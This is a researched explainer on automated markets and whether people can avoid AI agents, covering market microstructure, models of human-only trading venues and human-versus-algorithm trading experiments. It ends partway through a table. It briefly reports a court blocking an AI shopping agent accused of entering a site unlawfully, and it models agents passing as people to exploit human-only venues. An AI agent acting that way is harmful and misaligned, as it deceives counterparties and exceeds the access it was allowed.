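# Whether people can stay out of markets run mainly by automated agents

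## Automated markets and the ways of staying out of them

In an automated market, software makes most of the decisions about whether, when and at what price to trade. Share trading has become more automated over the past three decades. More recently, technology companies have begun to offer ordinary customers AI programs that search, negotiate and pay on their behalf. Any program that makes these trading decisions is an automated agent, from a short script that sells a share once its price falls below a set level to an AI model that books a family's holiday.

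Some people would rather keep such software out of their dealings. They may distrust it, find it hard to use, or want an alternative that works when the software fails. The law rarely stops them, but once most of the people and firms they deal with have automated, avoiding the software could take too much money or time, or mean losing too much access. No economy has fully adopted automated agents yet, so nobody has measured these burdens directly. The evidence comes from economic models, experiments, and markets and services that have partly automated.

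### How a market clears

Stock exchanges match most trades through an order book, which is a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet taken. Suppose the book for one share looks like this:

| Side | Price | Number of shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sellers | $10.03 | 200 |
| Sellers | $10.02 | 100 |
| Buyers | $10.00 | 100 |
| Buyers | $9.99 | 300 |

Nobody in the table can trade, because the highest price any buyer will pay ($10.00) is below the lowest price any seller will accept ($10.02). The market has cleared for now, since everyone whose prices overlapped has already traded. The next trade happens when somebody arrives who will buy at $10.02 or sell at $10.00.

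That two-cent gap is the spread. A person who wants to buy 100 shares at once pays $10.02, one cent above the midpoint of $10.01, and a person who wants to sell at once receives one cent less than the midpoint. An immediate trade therefore costs half the spread per share. Bigger orders cost more per share. A buyer of 250 shares takes all 100 at $10.02 and another 150 at $10.03, for an average of $10.026, or 1.6 cents above the midpoint. If 10,000 shares had been on offer at $10.02, the same order would have cost one cent a share and would not have moved the price. Traders call a market liquid when people can trade in it this way.

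Suppose the company announces something that makes the share worth $10.10. Whoever reads the news first buys the cheap shares, the sellers who are quick enough cancel their offers and ask for more, and the book forms again around $10.10. This is price discovery, the process by which trading brings information into prices. The seller who was still offering at $10.02 loses eight cents on each share sold.

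Economists call that danger adverse selection, the risk of trading with someone who knows more, and dealers cover it by widening the spread. Suppose one in ten of a dealer's customers knows the value is about to move ten cents in their favour, while the other nine know nothing. If the half-spread is *s* cents, the dealer earns *s* from each of the nine and loses 10 − *s* to the tenth. The dealer breaks even when 9*s* = 10 − *s*, which gives a half-spread of one cent. If two in ten customers are informed, the break-even half-spread is two cents. A channel that admits only people changes the mix of customers a dealer meets, and so can change the spread the dealer needs.

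When software posts most of the prices, the matching rule stays the same, but people who post prices by hand bear more of the losses from outdated offers. A program can withdraw its $10.02 offer a fraction of a millisecond after the news, while a person who entered the same offer hours earlier can't. If the programs compete with each other and have lower costs than the human dealers they replaced, the spread narrows, and someone who simply accepts the best available price pays less than before. The same small investor can therefore gain from automation when accepting a price and lose from it when posting one. Programs can also withdraw their offers all at once when something looks wrong, so a person who needs to sell at that moment finds few offers to buy.

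### Simple algorithms, high-frequency trading and AI agents

A simple trading algorithm follows fixed rules. A common one splits a large order into small pieces and places them over a day, so that the order doesn't move the price against the trader. High-frequency trading may use equally simple rules, but it profits from reacting within milliseconds or less, often by posting and cancelling offers faster than anyone else.

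AI agents entered markets more recently. LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, describes them as autonomous systems built on large language models that can take in information, reason about it and act over several steps without a person directing each one. Their owner can give them a loose goal, such as finding adequate car insurance within a budget, whereas a simple algorithm needs an exact rule. Speed matters much less for these agents than the number of options they can compare.

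European law puts all three under one definition when they trade securities. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, explains how it reads that definition in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm determines any single parameter of an order: whether to start it, its timing, its price, its quantity, or how to manage it after submission. Automatically splitting an order is enough to make the trading algorithmic. Software that only passes an order on to an exchange does not qualify. Neither does software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, provided the trader then carries out the trade without an algorithm.

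The statute mentions "limited or no human intervention", and ESMA expects some firms to argue that they fall outside it because a trader approves each order. ESMA rejects this argument because the algorithm still determined the order's terms, though its briefing is non-binding guidance. The law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that the related duties concern orders sent to trading venues, but many investment managers have no direct connection to one. CMS also notes that the underlying rules don't deal with AI explicitly. An AI model that picks an order's price therefore meets the same definition as a simple script.

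ESMA made this distinction for securities, but it is useful in other markets too. A shopper who asks a chatbot about washing machines and then chooses and buys one is still buying by hand, but one who taps "confirm" on a basket that an agent has filled is much closer to the trader with the approve button.

### Four ways of staying out

People who want to avoid automated agents can mean quite different things by it:

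- Placing orders by hand in an automated market. The person chooses the price and the quantity, and software may well be on the other side of the trade.
- Using a human-only channel, meaning a venue, queue or order type open only to people acting for themselves or through human brokers. An exchange floor with human brokers comes close to this.
- Keeping a manual fallback, a procedure run by people that takes over when the automated one fails. A shop that takes cash and writes out receipts when its card terminals go down has one.
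- Using a non-automated service all the time, such as a bank counter, a paper form or a telephone line with a person at the other end.

Some of these are cases of opting out, where a person remains a customer but refuses automated handling. Others are cases of exit, where the person leaves for another venue or does the job without a market. Exit is more demanding because the person must have an alternative.

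Handing the task to one's own AI agent belongs in neither group. Companies sometimes sell it as a way for customers to take back control, and the claim has some merit. LaMontagne's article reports on *The Coasean Singularity?*, a paper by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, which separates two kinds of agent. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes from the platform where the user is buying, like the rented shoes at a bowling alley, and the platform has reasons to make it favour the platform's own products. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user, works across many shops and follows the user's preferences. Somebody who mainly fears being outmatched by a seller's software may be better off with the second kind.

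But that person has joined the automated market. Software sets the terms of their purchases, and they face the same prices and breakdowns as everyone else. The same is true of investors who let AI agents operate their accounts, as some brokers now allow. Each person who delegates also leaves sellers with one fewer customer for whom they might keep a human channel open.

People also need permission to use their own agents. LaMontagne reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, after allegations that the agent had entered the site unlawfully. Amazon blocks outside agents in general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), while other retailers set different limits. Peyman Shahidi, one of the MIT researchers, told LaMontagne that firms and regulators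 are deciding these questions now and that their choices will be hard to reverse once defaults are in place.

### What makes an alternative viable

A right to avoid automation is worth little if the only human clerk works two hours a week in another town. Four tests help to tell a real alternative from a nominal one:

- *Existence.* People can actually use it today, where they live.
- *Cost.* The extra money, time and trouble are bearable for those who need it.
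- *Capacity.* It still works when many people need it at once.
- *Independence.* It doesn't rely on the automated market it is supposed to replace.

At some bank branches, a clerk types each request into the same system that runs the bank's app. Visiting one may cost no more than a bus fare. But when the app fails, a few clerks face thousands of customers, and the clerks' own system is probably down too, so the branch lacks both capacity and independence when people most want it. Cash is more independent because a banknote needs no network, but as people use less of it, fewer shops and banks have a reason to handle it.

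People who avoid automated markets can still depend on them in a less visible way. For example, a share-trading venue might admit no programs but copy its prices from an automated exchange. Its customers would deal only with people, but if the exchange stopped, they would have no price to trade at. This is a serious problem for customers who want protection against the failure of the machines, but not for those who just prefer a human broker.

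Placing orders by hand in an automated market fails the independence test by definition. It usually passes the other tests, which makes it the easiest way of staying out, but also the most limited.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Automation is furthest along in professional share trading. ESMA writes that professional trading without computer algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays", and that firms trading with their own money are the most likely to use them. This is the regulator's judgement, given without a percentage. It uses the broad definition above, which covers both a fund manager's order-slicing tool and a high-frequency trading firm's algorithms.

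The available percentages for high-frequency trading alone are old. ESMA's first study of the subject covered 100 stocks from nine EU countries in May 2013. As summarised in CMS's *ESMA* (2014), it put the high-frequency share at between 24% and 43% of the value traded, depending on the method used to identify it. More recently, ESMA (2026) found that about 75–80% of European share volume went through order books between 2022 and 2025. These order books are versions of the table above, and professionals mostly use software to place their orders.

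By contrast, the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, reports in *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025) that 59% of currency trading was electronic in April 2025, a share that had hardly changed since the previous survey three years earlier. Traders still use the telephone and other voice methods for large trades, to avoid moving the price, and for contracts with unusual terms. This is decent evidence that a human way of trading can survive alongside an electronic one when it does something better.

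It is weaker evidence about automation itself. A person can click on an electronic price, and a dealer can quote a software-calculated price by telephone. According to BIS, dealers also match more than 80% of customers' trades inside their own pools, so most of these trades never reach an open market where an outsider could see who or what set the price.

Consumers have barely begun to buy through automated agents. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that AI agents placed $20 million of orders through the payment company Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments Stripe processed over the same days of 2025. The agents' share of the number of orders appears even smaller, and *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts it at about one in 6,150 on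 Black Friday.

Spending by AI agents is growing very fast, from almost nothing. According to Stripe figures in FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026), it reached up to 115 times its 1 September level over the Black Friday–Cyber Monday weekend, a pace of more than $1 billion a year. That implies a starting level of about $9 million a year, which is less than many single shops take.

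The much larger figures that also circulate are mostly for purchases that AI influenced. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reports that Salesforce, a business software company, had projected that AI would drive $75.8 billion of $357 billion in worldwide spending that week, but the article puts autonomous agents at under 1% of transactions. Shoppers seem willing to take AI's advice but reluctant to let it handle the purchase. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions.

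All of these figures cover only the buyer's side. A customer who fills the basket by hand may still pay a price that the seller's software set a minute earlier. More than 99% of purchases still happen without a buying agent, so shops have good reason to serve people who don't use one. How shops treat these people now is weak evidence of how they would treat them if they were a small minority.

Forecasters disagree about how soon that could become a practical question. Ndidi Oteh, who runs the marketing and design firm Accenture Song, said that agents could make 10% of purchases in the next holiday season (quoted in Lichtenberg, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, 2026). The research firm EMARKETER projects in *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) that "AI-driven" commerce, a broader category, will grow from roughly 3% of American online sales in 2026 to 15% by 2030. Even if both are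 right, most shoppers in 2030 would still do their own buying.

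## What economic models predict for a separate human channel

Economists have rarely modelled a market that admits only people, but they have studied similar markets for about forty years, such as small exchanges that compete with large ones and dealers who accept orders only from ordinary investors. Two forces in those models make a human channel hard to sustain. Traders gather where other traders are, so small venues tend to lose them, and as users leave, those who remain each bear a larger share of a service's fixed costs. A third force makes a human channel easier to sustain, because a dealer can offer better prices in a venue that keeps out customers who know more than the dealer does.

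Nobody has the numbers needed to estimate how strong each force would be in a market full of AI agents. The worked examples on adverse selection and fixed costs below use invented figures for illustration.

### Why small venues tend to empty

Buyers and sellers want to trade where they can find each other. *Trading Volume and Asset Liquidity* (Pagano, 1989) models traders who choose a market based on where they expect others to go. If trading costs the same in two markets, everyone ends up in one of them. If the costs differ, the outcome depends on what traders expect. Trade may still gather in one market, or large traders may use a separate market or search privately for someone to trade with.

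In this model the large traders go elsewhere, which fits the currency traders who still use the telephone for big orders. Small customers have no big order to protect, so they would need some other reason to accept a market with less trading. Pagano also found that splitting trade between two markets makes traders worse off overall, though he could not rank the outcomes when the alternative is a private search.

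A companion paper, Pagano's *Endogenous Market Thinness and Stock Price Volatility* (1989), explains why a market with few traders may stay that way. When there are few buyers, a temporary rush of sell orders can move the price a long way, even if the underlying business is steady. These swings drive away cautious traders, so the next rush moves the price even further. Incentives that bring in more investors can break this cycle, and the larger market may then sustain itself. A human venue might therefore need only a temporary subsidy, if the subsidy made it big enough.

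Many models imply that any venue with less than half the traders will lose those it has. Ellison and Fudenberg (2003), in *Knife-Edge or Plateau*, argue that these models overlook how a trader who switches venues changes prices. For example, if one venue has 300 buyers and 300 sellers and another has 100 of each, a seller who leaves the smaller one becomes the 301st seller facing 300 buyers, which pushes the price down slightly. In bigger markets, this loss and the benefit of moving to the larger venue shrink at the same rate, so the loss can still be enough to keep the seller from moving.

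Their condition for survival is fairly simple when both venues have the same ratio of buyers to sellers. Let *k* be the advantage of size divided by the price impact of moving. The smaller venue can survive if its share of all traders is at least

*k* / (1 + 2*k*).

If a venue's size hardly matters, *k* is close to zero and a tiny venue can last, but the minimum share rises toward one half as size matters more. Ellison and Fudenberg applied this to a version of Pagano's model in which the random shocks to people's holdings are about as large as the trades they expected to make. In that version, *k* is about 0.6, and a venue needs about 27% of the traders to last. They warn that such models are hard to calibrate, so the existence of a threshold matters more than the exact percentage.

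Their real-world example is American furniture-making. Of 219 large upholstered-furniture plants, 74 are in North Carolina, 52 in Mississippi and 27 in California, while nineteen states have none. Several centres of different sizes coexist, but places below some minimum size have lost the industry. Ellison, Fudenberg and Möbius (2003), in *Competing Auctions*, found similar coexistence between auction sites, even though larger auctions are more efficient.

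A human venue with 5% of the traders would fail the 27% test, but that test assumes that each trader picks one venue and cares only about the outcome of the trade. Traders who would accept a slightly worse price to deal with a person can keep a smaller venue open. A dealer who always stands ready to buy and sell also helps, because customers then don't need to arrive at the same time. Whether a dealer will do this at a good price depends on who the customers are.

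### When keeping agents out improves the price

Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* that adverse selection alone is enough to create a spread, even if the dealer has no running costs and makes no profit. In their model, customers arrive anonymously, one at a time, and each buys one unit, sells one unit or leaves.

For example, let an asset be worth either 99 or 101 with equal chance, and let 20 of 100 traders know which. The other 80 trade for reasons of their own, such as needing cash, and are equally likely to buy or sell. The dealer sells at 100 + *s* and buys at 100 − *s*. On average the dealer earns *s* from each uninformed trader. An informed trader buys when the asset is worth 101 and sells when it is worth 99, and so takes 1 − *s* from the dealer either way. The dealer breaks even when

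80*s* = 20(1 − *s*),

which gives a half-spread of 0.20. In this example the half-spread always equals the informed traders' share of the customers.

Now 50 of the uninformed traders, all of them people, move to a human-only venue. The remaining 30 uninformed traders use software and can't follow.

| Who trades where | Half-spread in the human venue | Half-spread in the open market |
| --- | --- | --- |
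| All 100 in one market | none exists | 20/100 = 0.20 |
| 50 uninformed people move out | 0/50 = 0 | 20/50 = 0.40 |
| 10 informed agents then pass as people | 10/60 ≈ 0.17 | 10/40 = 0.25 |

The people who move save 0.20 each, or 10 in total. Of that, 6 comes from the 30 uninformed traders left behind, who pay more than before, and 4 comes from the informed traders' losses. The human channel here mainly shifts costs onto ordinary customers who use software, rather than reducing what informed traders gain.

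People also lose this gain if enough agents pass as human. Before any agent gets in, an informed agent makes 0.60 per trade in the open market, while the first to pass as a person would make about 0.98. After ten have entered, an agent makes 0.83 in the human venue and 0.75 outside. If passing is free, agents keep entering until 12 or 13 are in, when both half-spreads are back at about 0.20 and people have gained nothing. In this example, the human venue's price advantage can't stay larger than what it costs an agent to pass as a person. If that cost is 0.10 per trade, agents stop entering when the human venue is 0.10 cheaper.

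The cost of passing an agent off as a person may turn out to be low. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to mimic people effectively in many situations. They point out that requiring a login helps little, because a person can log in and then start an agent. They also discuss proof of personhood, a system that certifies that each account belongs to a different person, for instance by scanning the iris. This stops one person from opening a thousand accounts, but many people would have to adopt it before it made much difference. It also doesn't establish whether a person or an agent is using the account once it is open.

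Even a perfect test for whether a trader is human would only roughly separate informed traders from uninformed ones. It would admit a company insider who trades by hand and exclude a household's AI agent selling a few shares to pay for a new boiler, although only the insider's trades draw on private information. If ordinary customers delegate more of their trading, a human-only rule will turn away more harmless orders.

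### Who keeps the savings

Dealers sorted customers in a similar way long before AI agents. *A simple model of payment for order flow* (Battalio and Holden, 2001) describes dealers who paid brokers one or two cents a share for ordinary investors' orders and turned away professionals' orders. Bernard Madoff's trading firm, a major buyer, handled over 10% of all orders in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 1991. Some dealers refused orders from the cheapest brokers because professionals used those brokers. They also dropped brokers who sent a series of large orders in the same share. Some exchanges now have formal rules for recognising small investors' orders, so they can sort customers more openly.

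Critics call this cream-skimming, since the dealers take the safe orders and leave the risky ones to the main exchange. Easley, Kiefer and O'Hara (1996), in *Cream-Skimming or Profit-Sharing?*, tested this claim by comparing orders executed in New York with those executed on the Cincinnati Stock Exchange, where many of the purchased orders went. The New York orders carried significantly more information, as would be expected from cream-skimming. In the estimates Battalio and Holden report for the airline US Air in late 1990, 19.81% of trades in New York came from informed traders, compared with 10.26% in Cincinnati.

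This is good evidence that a channel for ordinary investors can attract safer orders, but the evidence is indirect. Easley and colleagues used imbalances between buying and selling to infer what the traders knew.

It also doesn't follow that the investors got the savings. In Battalio and Holden's model, which extends Glosten and Milgrom's, the dealer must fill each purchased order at a price no worse than the best one on the main exchange. The customer therefore pays the same spread as everybody else, and any saving first reaches the broker as a payment from the dealer. With figures chosen to match US Air, the half-spread is 4.26 cents a share in both places. The customer's total cost, including the broker's commission or rebate, depends on competition:

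| Competition among dealers | Customer's total cost per share |
| --- | --- |
| Competing dealers on the main exchange, no separate channel | 3.54 cents |
| The same, plus one dealer who buys ordinary investors' orders | 4.26 cents |
| The same, plus several dealers who compete to buy them | 3.54 cents |

In the model, a single buyer of orders pays brokers almost nothing and keeps the savings. Competing buyers bid the payments up, and competing brokers pass them on to customers as a rebate of 0.72 cents. Even with the rebate, the customer pays exactly what one competitive market would have charged, because brokers set one commission for all their customers. Ordinary investors therefore share the benefit of their safer orders with the professionals.

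People can still gain if the main exchange was overcharging them. Battalio and Holden think this happened in New York, where a monopolist in their model could have charged as much as 39.50 cents. Spreads didn't change when Madoff's firm entered, and cheap online brokers that accepted payment for order flow appeared later, which suggests that total costs fell. But they couldn't measure the fall directly because they had no data on individual brokers' commissions.

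### Where the human venue gets its price

In the example with 100 traders, nobody in the human venue knows whether the asset is worth 99 or 101. This makes trading there cheap, but it also means the trades reveal nothing about the asset's value.

Suppose the asset is worth 101 and the first two customers in the open market both buy. The dealer there knows that 20 of the 50 customers are informed and buy only when the value is 101, so the dealer's estimate rises from 100 to 100.40 after the first purchase and to 100.69 after the second. Two purchases in the human venue would leave the estimate at 100, because the asset's value doesn't affect how likely those customers are to buy.

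If the dealer in the human venue kept selling at 100 while the open market paid 100.40, anyone watching the open market would be an informed trader, able to buy from the dealer and resell at a profit. To avoid these losses, the dealer has to copy the open market's price, so the human venue fails the test of independence. People who had left the open market would still trade at prices set largely by agents.

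The open market could shut down if too many people left it. If 65 of the uninformed traders moved out instead of 50, the half-spread in the open market would be 20/35, or about 0.57. If the remaining 15 refused to pay more than 0.50, they would stop trading, and the dealer, left with only informed customers, would stop too. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a market that closes this way stays closed until the informed traders leave or their information comes out some other way. The human channel can therefore be cheap only while enough uninformed traders stay in the open market.

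Running costs can make the separation wasteful for everyone. If the human venue costs 0.30 per trade to run, its 50 users would be better off returning together to a single market with a half-spread of 0.20. But a person who returned alone would pay about 0.39, so nobody would. The uninformed traders outside pay 0.40 instead of 0.20, and the informed ones earn less than they did in the single market. People would not leave a 0.20 market one by one for a 0.30 venue, but they could end up there if the venue was cheap when it opened and its costs rose later.

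Biais, Foucault and Moinas studied a related choice for high-speed traders in *Equilibrium Fast Trading*. In their model, fast connections help institutions find good prices but also let fast traders see market information before slow ones do. Institutions ignore the harm to others and invest too much in speed. Offering one market that accepts fast traders and another that bans them is better than a complete ban, but the best outcome in the model is a single market with a tax on investment in speed. This weakens the case for a separate venue whose only purpose is to protect slow traders from fast ones. The model does not account for people who want a human channel because they distrust software or can't use it.

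### Fixed costs spread over fewer users

A telephone line, a network of counters or a system for handling paper forms costs a lot to keep open even when few people use it. Suppose a human-run service costs £75 million a year, whatever the number of users. Ten million people might use it, and the most each would pay is spread evenly between £0 and £40 a year. At a price of £10 a year, three-quarters of them, or 7.5 million people, sign up, and their payments just cover the cost.

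Then an automated alternative improves, and people become less willing to pay for the human one.

| Most that anyone would pay | Lowest price that covers the cost | Users | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £40 | £10 | 7.5 million | £75 million |
| £30 | £15 | 5 million | £75 million |
| £28 | none | none, since the service closes | at most £70 million |

At a top value of £28, the best price is £14, which brings in 5 million users and leaves the service £5 million short. A higher price would drive away too many people, and a lower one would bring in too little from each. The first £10 fall in the top value raises the price by half, and a further £2 fall closes the service. A provider that watched only its accounts in the early years might not expect the service to close so suddenly.

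A fall in the number of potential users has the same effect. If *N* people might use the service and the keenest would pay *V*, the most it can collect is *NV*/4. With *V* back at £40, the service only just survives if *N* falls from 10 million to 7.5 million. So people who willingly switch to an agent can remove the choice for others who would pay a lot to keep it.

A service can close even when it is worth more to its users than it costs to run. When the top value is £28, the average person values the service at £14, so the ten million people together would get £140 million of value from a £75 million service if it were free. A provider that charges everyone the same price can't collect most of that value. In this example, the service closes despite being worth more than its cost whenever the top value is between £15 and £30, which is a wide range. This is the strongest economic argument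 for a subsidy or a legal duty to keep such a service open. It applies only if people really value the service that much, and those who would not have to pay have good reason to exaggerate.

Real services differ from the example in ways that have opposing effects. Extra users cost something to serve, so a smaller service is somewhat cheaper to run. Managers can also cut opening hours instead of closing, which saves money but makes the service less useful to those who still want it. In the example, people who never visit a counter but would need one during a system failure pay nothing towards it.

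The automated side may get cheaper as it grows. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that agents produce training data as they work, which improves the next generation of agents, and that a firm can copy each improvement across all of them. If this lowers the cost of each additional unit, production will tend to concentrate in a few firms. Each user who left the human service for an automated rival would then add to that rival's advantage.

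### When sellers build for agents first

People without agents currently benefit from how primitive most shopping agents are. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Agentic Economy* that many general-purpose agents use ordinary websites by pointing and clicking as a person would. Sellers therefore need those websites for agents as well as for people. Rothschild and colleagues expect that customers' assistant agents will eventually talk directly to sellers' service agents instead. Sales to people without agents would then have to justify the cost of the website on their own.

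"The Agentic Economy" separates two changes that are easy to confuse. Interactions become *unscripted* when technology lets agents discuss anything in ordinary language instead of filling in fixed forms. They become *unrestricted* when any agent may deal with any other, which depends on market power and on who makes the rules. Agents could be technically able to talk to everyone and still be confined to a closed network, or "walled garden", like today's app stores. For example, in March 2025 Meta launched service agents for businesses that only users of its own platforms could reach. The alternative is an open "web of agents", in which customers and businesses control their own agents and any of them can connect.

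Rothschild and colleagues favour open networks because closed ones let a few companies take large profits and restrict competition. It is less clear which kind is better for people without agents. The owner of a closed network could maintain one human channel for thousands of sellers and spread the cost over all of them, but it could also remove that channel for everyone with a single decision. In an open network, each small seller would have to decide whether a human channel was worth paying for. Businesses that depend on advertising have more reason to keep one, since they may prefer human visitors to agents.

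Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, describes markets with no user interface at all. Agents might buy small pieces of content or data for less than a cent each. If a person values their time at £12 an hour, the five seconds they take to approve a payment are worth about 1.7p, more than the purchase itself. This would keep people out of such a market even if no law excluded them. Rothschild also expects many businesses that now work through websites to become "agent-first".

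Shahidi and colleagues think that agent-only storefronts may spread, but they also describe websites that offer a fast data connection for agents alongside the usual pages for people. A business's choice between the two should depend largely on the fixed cost of serving people separately. A simple web page costs little to maintain, so it could survive with few human visitors, but a staffed telephone line could not survive with so few callers. This suggests that people may find it much easier to avoid using an agent of their own than to reach a human employee.

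Letting people use a market alongside agents doesn't guarantee them equal treatment. An agent can negotiate with many landlords at once and start months before the move, while a person soon runs out of time and patience. Agents can also flood a channel that people share with them. Shahidi and colleagues point to employers who receive so many AI-assisted job applications that choosing between them becomes harder. They expect platforms to respond with charges or limits, such as a fee for each social media post, which would also apply to people who write everything themselves. But proof that a person made something may become more valuable as machine-made material multiplies, which would raise what some customers will pay for a human channel.

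People may also do better without an agent at some tasks. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited pool of possible partners on behalf of their owners. Each clone represents its owner slightly inaccurately. When enough different qualities matter, these small errors add up, and people get a better match by meeting just two others in person. A human matchmaking or hiring service could then keep its customers through the quality of its matches alone. The result applies to choices with many dimensions, so it doesn't show that people would do better buying simple goods such as washing powder themselves.

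These papers are arguments about what could happen, supported by few measurements. *The Agentic Economy* was written entirely by people who work at Microsoft, and one of Shahidi's co-authors works at Amazon. Both companies have a commercial interest in how agents reach customers. This doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but much more of the analysis is about people who have agents than about people who refuse them.

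### Rules that a human channel would need

Markets already rely on institutions that identify people and hold them responsible. Hadfield and Koh point out that these took centuries to build, from the legal surnames that the Qin state imposed in China to modern birth registers and company registration. When Hadfield and Koh wrote, AI agents had nothing equivalent. A venue that wants to exclude agents has to recognise them, so an agent register would help it turn away those listed. But a register alone would not expose unregistered agents.

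A register would also help people who stay in the open market and trade by hand. One option Hadfield and Koh discuss is to require a registered person or company to answer for everything an agent does. Somebody cheated by an agent would then know whom to sue. But the law rarely holds people liable for harm they could not foresee or prevent, and owners increasingly give agents very general instructions. The other option is to treat the agent like a company, which can own assets and be sued in its own name. This protects a customer only if the agent has enough assets to pay.

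Hadfield and Koh also consider licensing agents that work in fields such as law or finance, much as human professionals are licensed. The licence might confine agents to approved platforms where others can monitor them. That could make a human channel easier to police, since agents would have designated places to trade. Licensing could also weaken demand for a human channel, because people who now avoid agents out of distrust might accept a licensed one.

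A venue cannot work out from these models what spread it would need or how many customers it would keep. The spread depends on how often people and agents trade on better information. The dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's model knows this, but a real dealer has to estimate it while both groups keep changing. Predicting the number of customers would require observing what people pay to avoid software when the software is good and cheap. Hadfield and Koh add that there are few tests of how agents behave among other agents, and that findings about one generation of AI models may not hold for the next. They also warn that small differences between human and AI behaviour can become large once many agents react to each other.

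## Experiments in which people and software trade together

In a laboratory, economists can measure some of what their models have to assume. The experimenter tells each participant privately what the goods are worth to them, and can then calculate how much everybody could have gained from trading and how much each person or program did gain. Experiments that mix people with trading algorithms go back to 2001, but most of the newer studies of AI agents include no human traders.

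### IBM's auction experiment

Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM (2001), in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*, put people and trading software into the same market for the first time. They used a continuous double auction, which has much the same rules as a stock exchange's order book. Each buyer had a private maximum price per unit, and each seller had a private minimum. A trader's profit, which economists call surplus, was the difference between this limit and the trade price.

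Experimenters score traders by their efficiency, meaning their profit as a percentage of what they would have earned if everyone had traded at the price where supply equals demand. Suppose that price is 100, a buyer can pay up to 120, and a seller can accept as little as 80. If they trade at 100, each earns 20 and scores 100%. If the buyer gets impatient and pays 110, the seller earns 30 and scores 150%, while the buyer earns 10 and scores 50%. A group of traders can therefore score above 100%, but only at other traders' expense.

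IBM used two fairly simple programs. One, called ZIP, adds a profit margin to its limit, so a seller with a minimum of $2.00 and a margin of 10% asks for $2.20. It then raises or lowers the margin depending on what other traders accept. The other, a version of an algorithm called GD, uses recent orders to estimate how likely each price is to attract a trade, and posts the price with the highest expected profit. IBM slowed both programs so people had a reasonable chance of trading with them. The slow version paused for about five seconds. The fast versions paused for about one second, but a new quote or trade ended the pause early.

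The software beat the people in all six sessions. Its average efficiency was 102.6%, about 17% higher than the people's 87.6%, according to *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, a review published by the British government. The software's raw profit was 41% higher (10,381 against 7,358), but the efficiency scores are the better guide because they adjust for how much each side could have earned.

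This surprised the researchers, because earlier auctions had come close to perfect efficiency both when all the traders were people and when all were software. Prices in the mixed market also stayed far from the level that balanced supply and demand. So the people may have done worse because the market was mixed, not because they were bad at trading. But that inference relies on comparing IBM's participants with different people in earlier experiments, and IBM ran only one session with each version of ZIP, fast and slow.

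The first reported replication came ten years later, in De Luca and Cliff's *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux*. Each market had six people and six programs, with three buyers and three sellers in each group. The people had never traded electronically for a living. After a short briefing, they traded for ten rounds of three minutes, and the experimenters changed the limits every two rounds to move the balancing price. Two sessions used ZIP, and two used GDX, a later version of GD that also considers whether to hold a unit back for a better price.

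| Software in the session | Software's efficiency | People's efficiency | Whole market's efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZIP | 101.0% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| ZIP | 103.7% | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| GDX | 105.5% | 78.9% | 92.3% |
| GDX | 107.4% | 80.9% | 94.3% |

On average the software earned about 22% more than the people, but the people nearly kept up with ZIP in one session and fell far behind GDX in the other two. In the GDX sessions the people ended up about 20 points short of full efficiency, while the software finished only 5 to 7 points above it. Nobody earned the remaining 12 to 16 points, because some profitable trades never happened or the wrong traders made them.

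The pay may have made the people look like worse traders than they were. Everyone got £20 however they traded, and only the top two earned bonuses, of £40 and £20. Someone in fifth place halfway through had little financial reason to keep trying.

### What later laboratory markets found

In later experiments, software did not always beat people. In *Speed traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2023) varied the number of buyers and sellers and found that very fast ZIP traders often earned less than slower ones or than people. A seller that cuts its price every second drives down the price it receives. Slow ZIP buyers beat human buyers at first in some markets, but the people caught up by the end of the session. In a 2007 experiment by Steve Gjerstad, one of GD's inventors, patient programs earned the most and people the least, though human buyers did about as well as automated ones. In *Algorithmic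 trading in experimental markets with human traders*, Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues survey these studies and conclude that algorithms earn more on average, particularly early on, while people may adapt more quickly to extreme price swings.

Speed can also separate people from software without anyone intending it. Cartlidge and Cliff (2018), in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*, found that when programs reacted much faster than people can, programs and people each traded more among themselves, and the market as a whole became less efficient. People in such a market get some of the isolation of a human-only channel, but they haven't chosen it, and the software can still take advantage of any offer they leave open.

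*Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth, 2023) is the most useful study for judging a separate market because it includes markets with no software. Participants traded an asset whose final value was either high or low, and a public announcement partway through gave them information about which. Some participants valued the asset more than others did, so trading could leave both sides better off. Each market had one large trader, with more cash and more of the asset than the rest. This trader was a person, an algorithm that posted offers, or an algorithm that accepted other people's offers.

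| Who played the large trader | Share of possible gains achieved | Effect on the average person's earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person | 35% | baseline |
| Algorithm that posts offers | 60% | none |
| Algorithm that accepts offers | 43% | lower |

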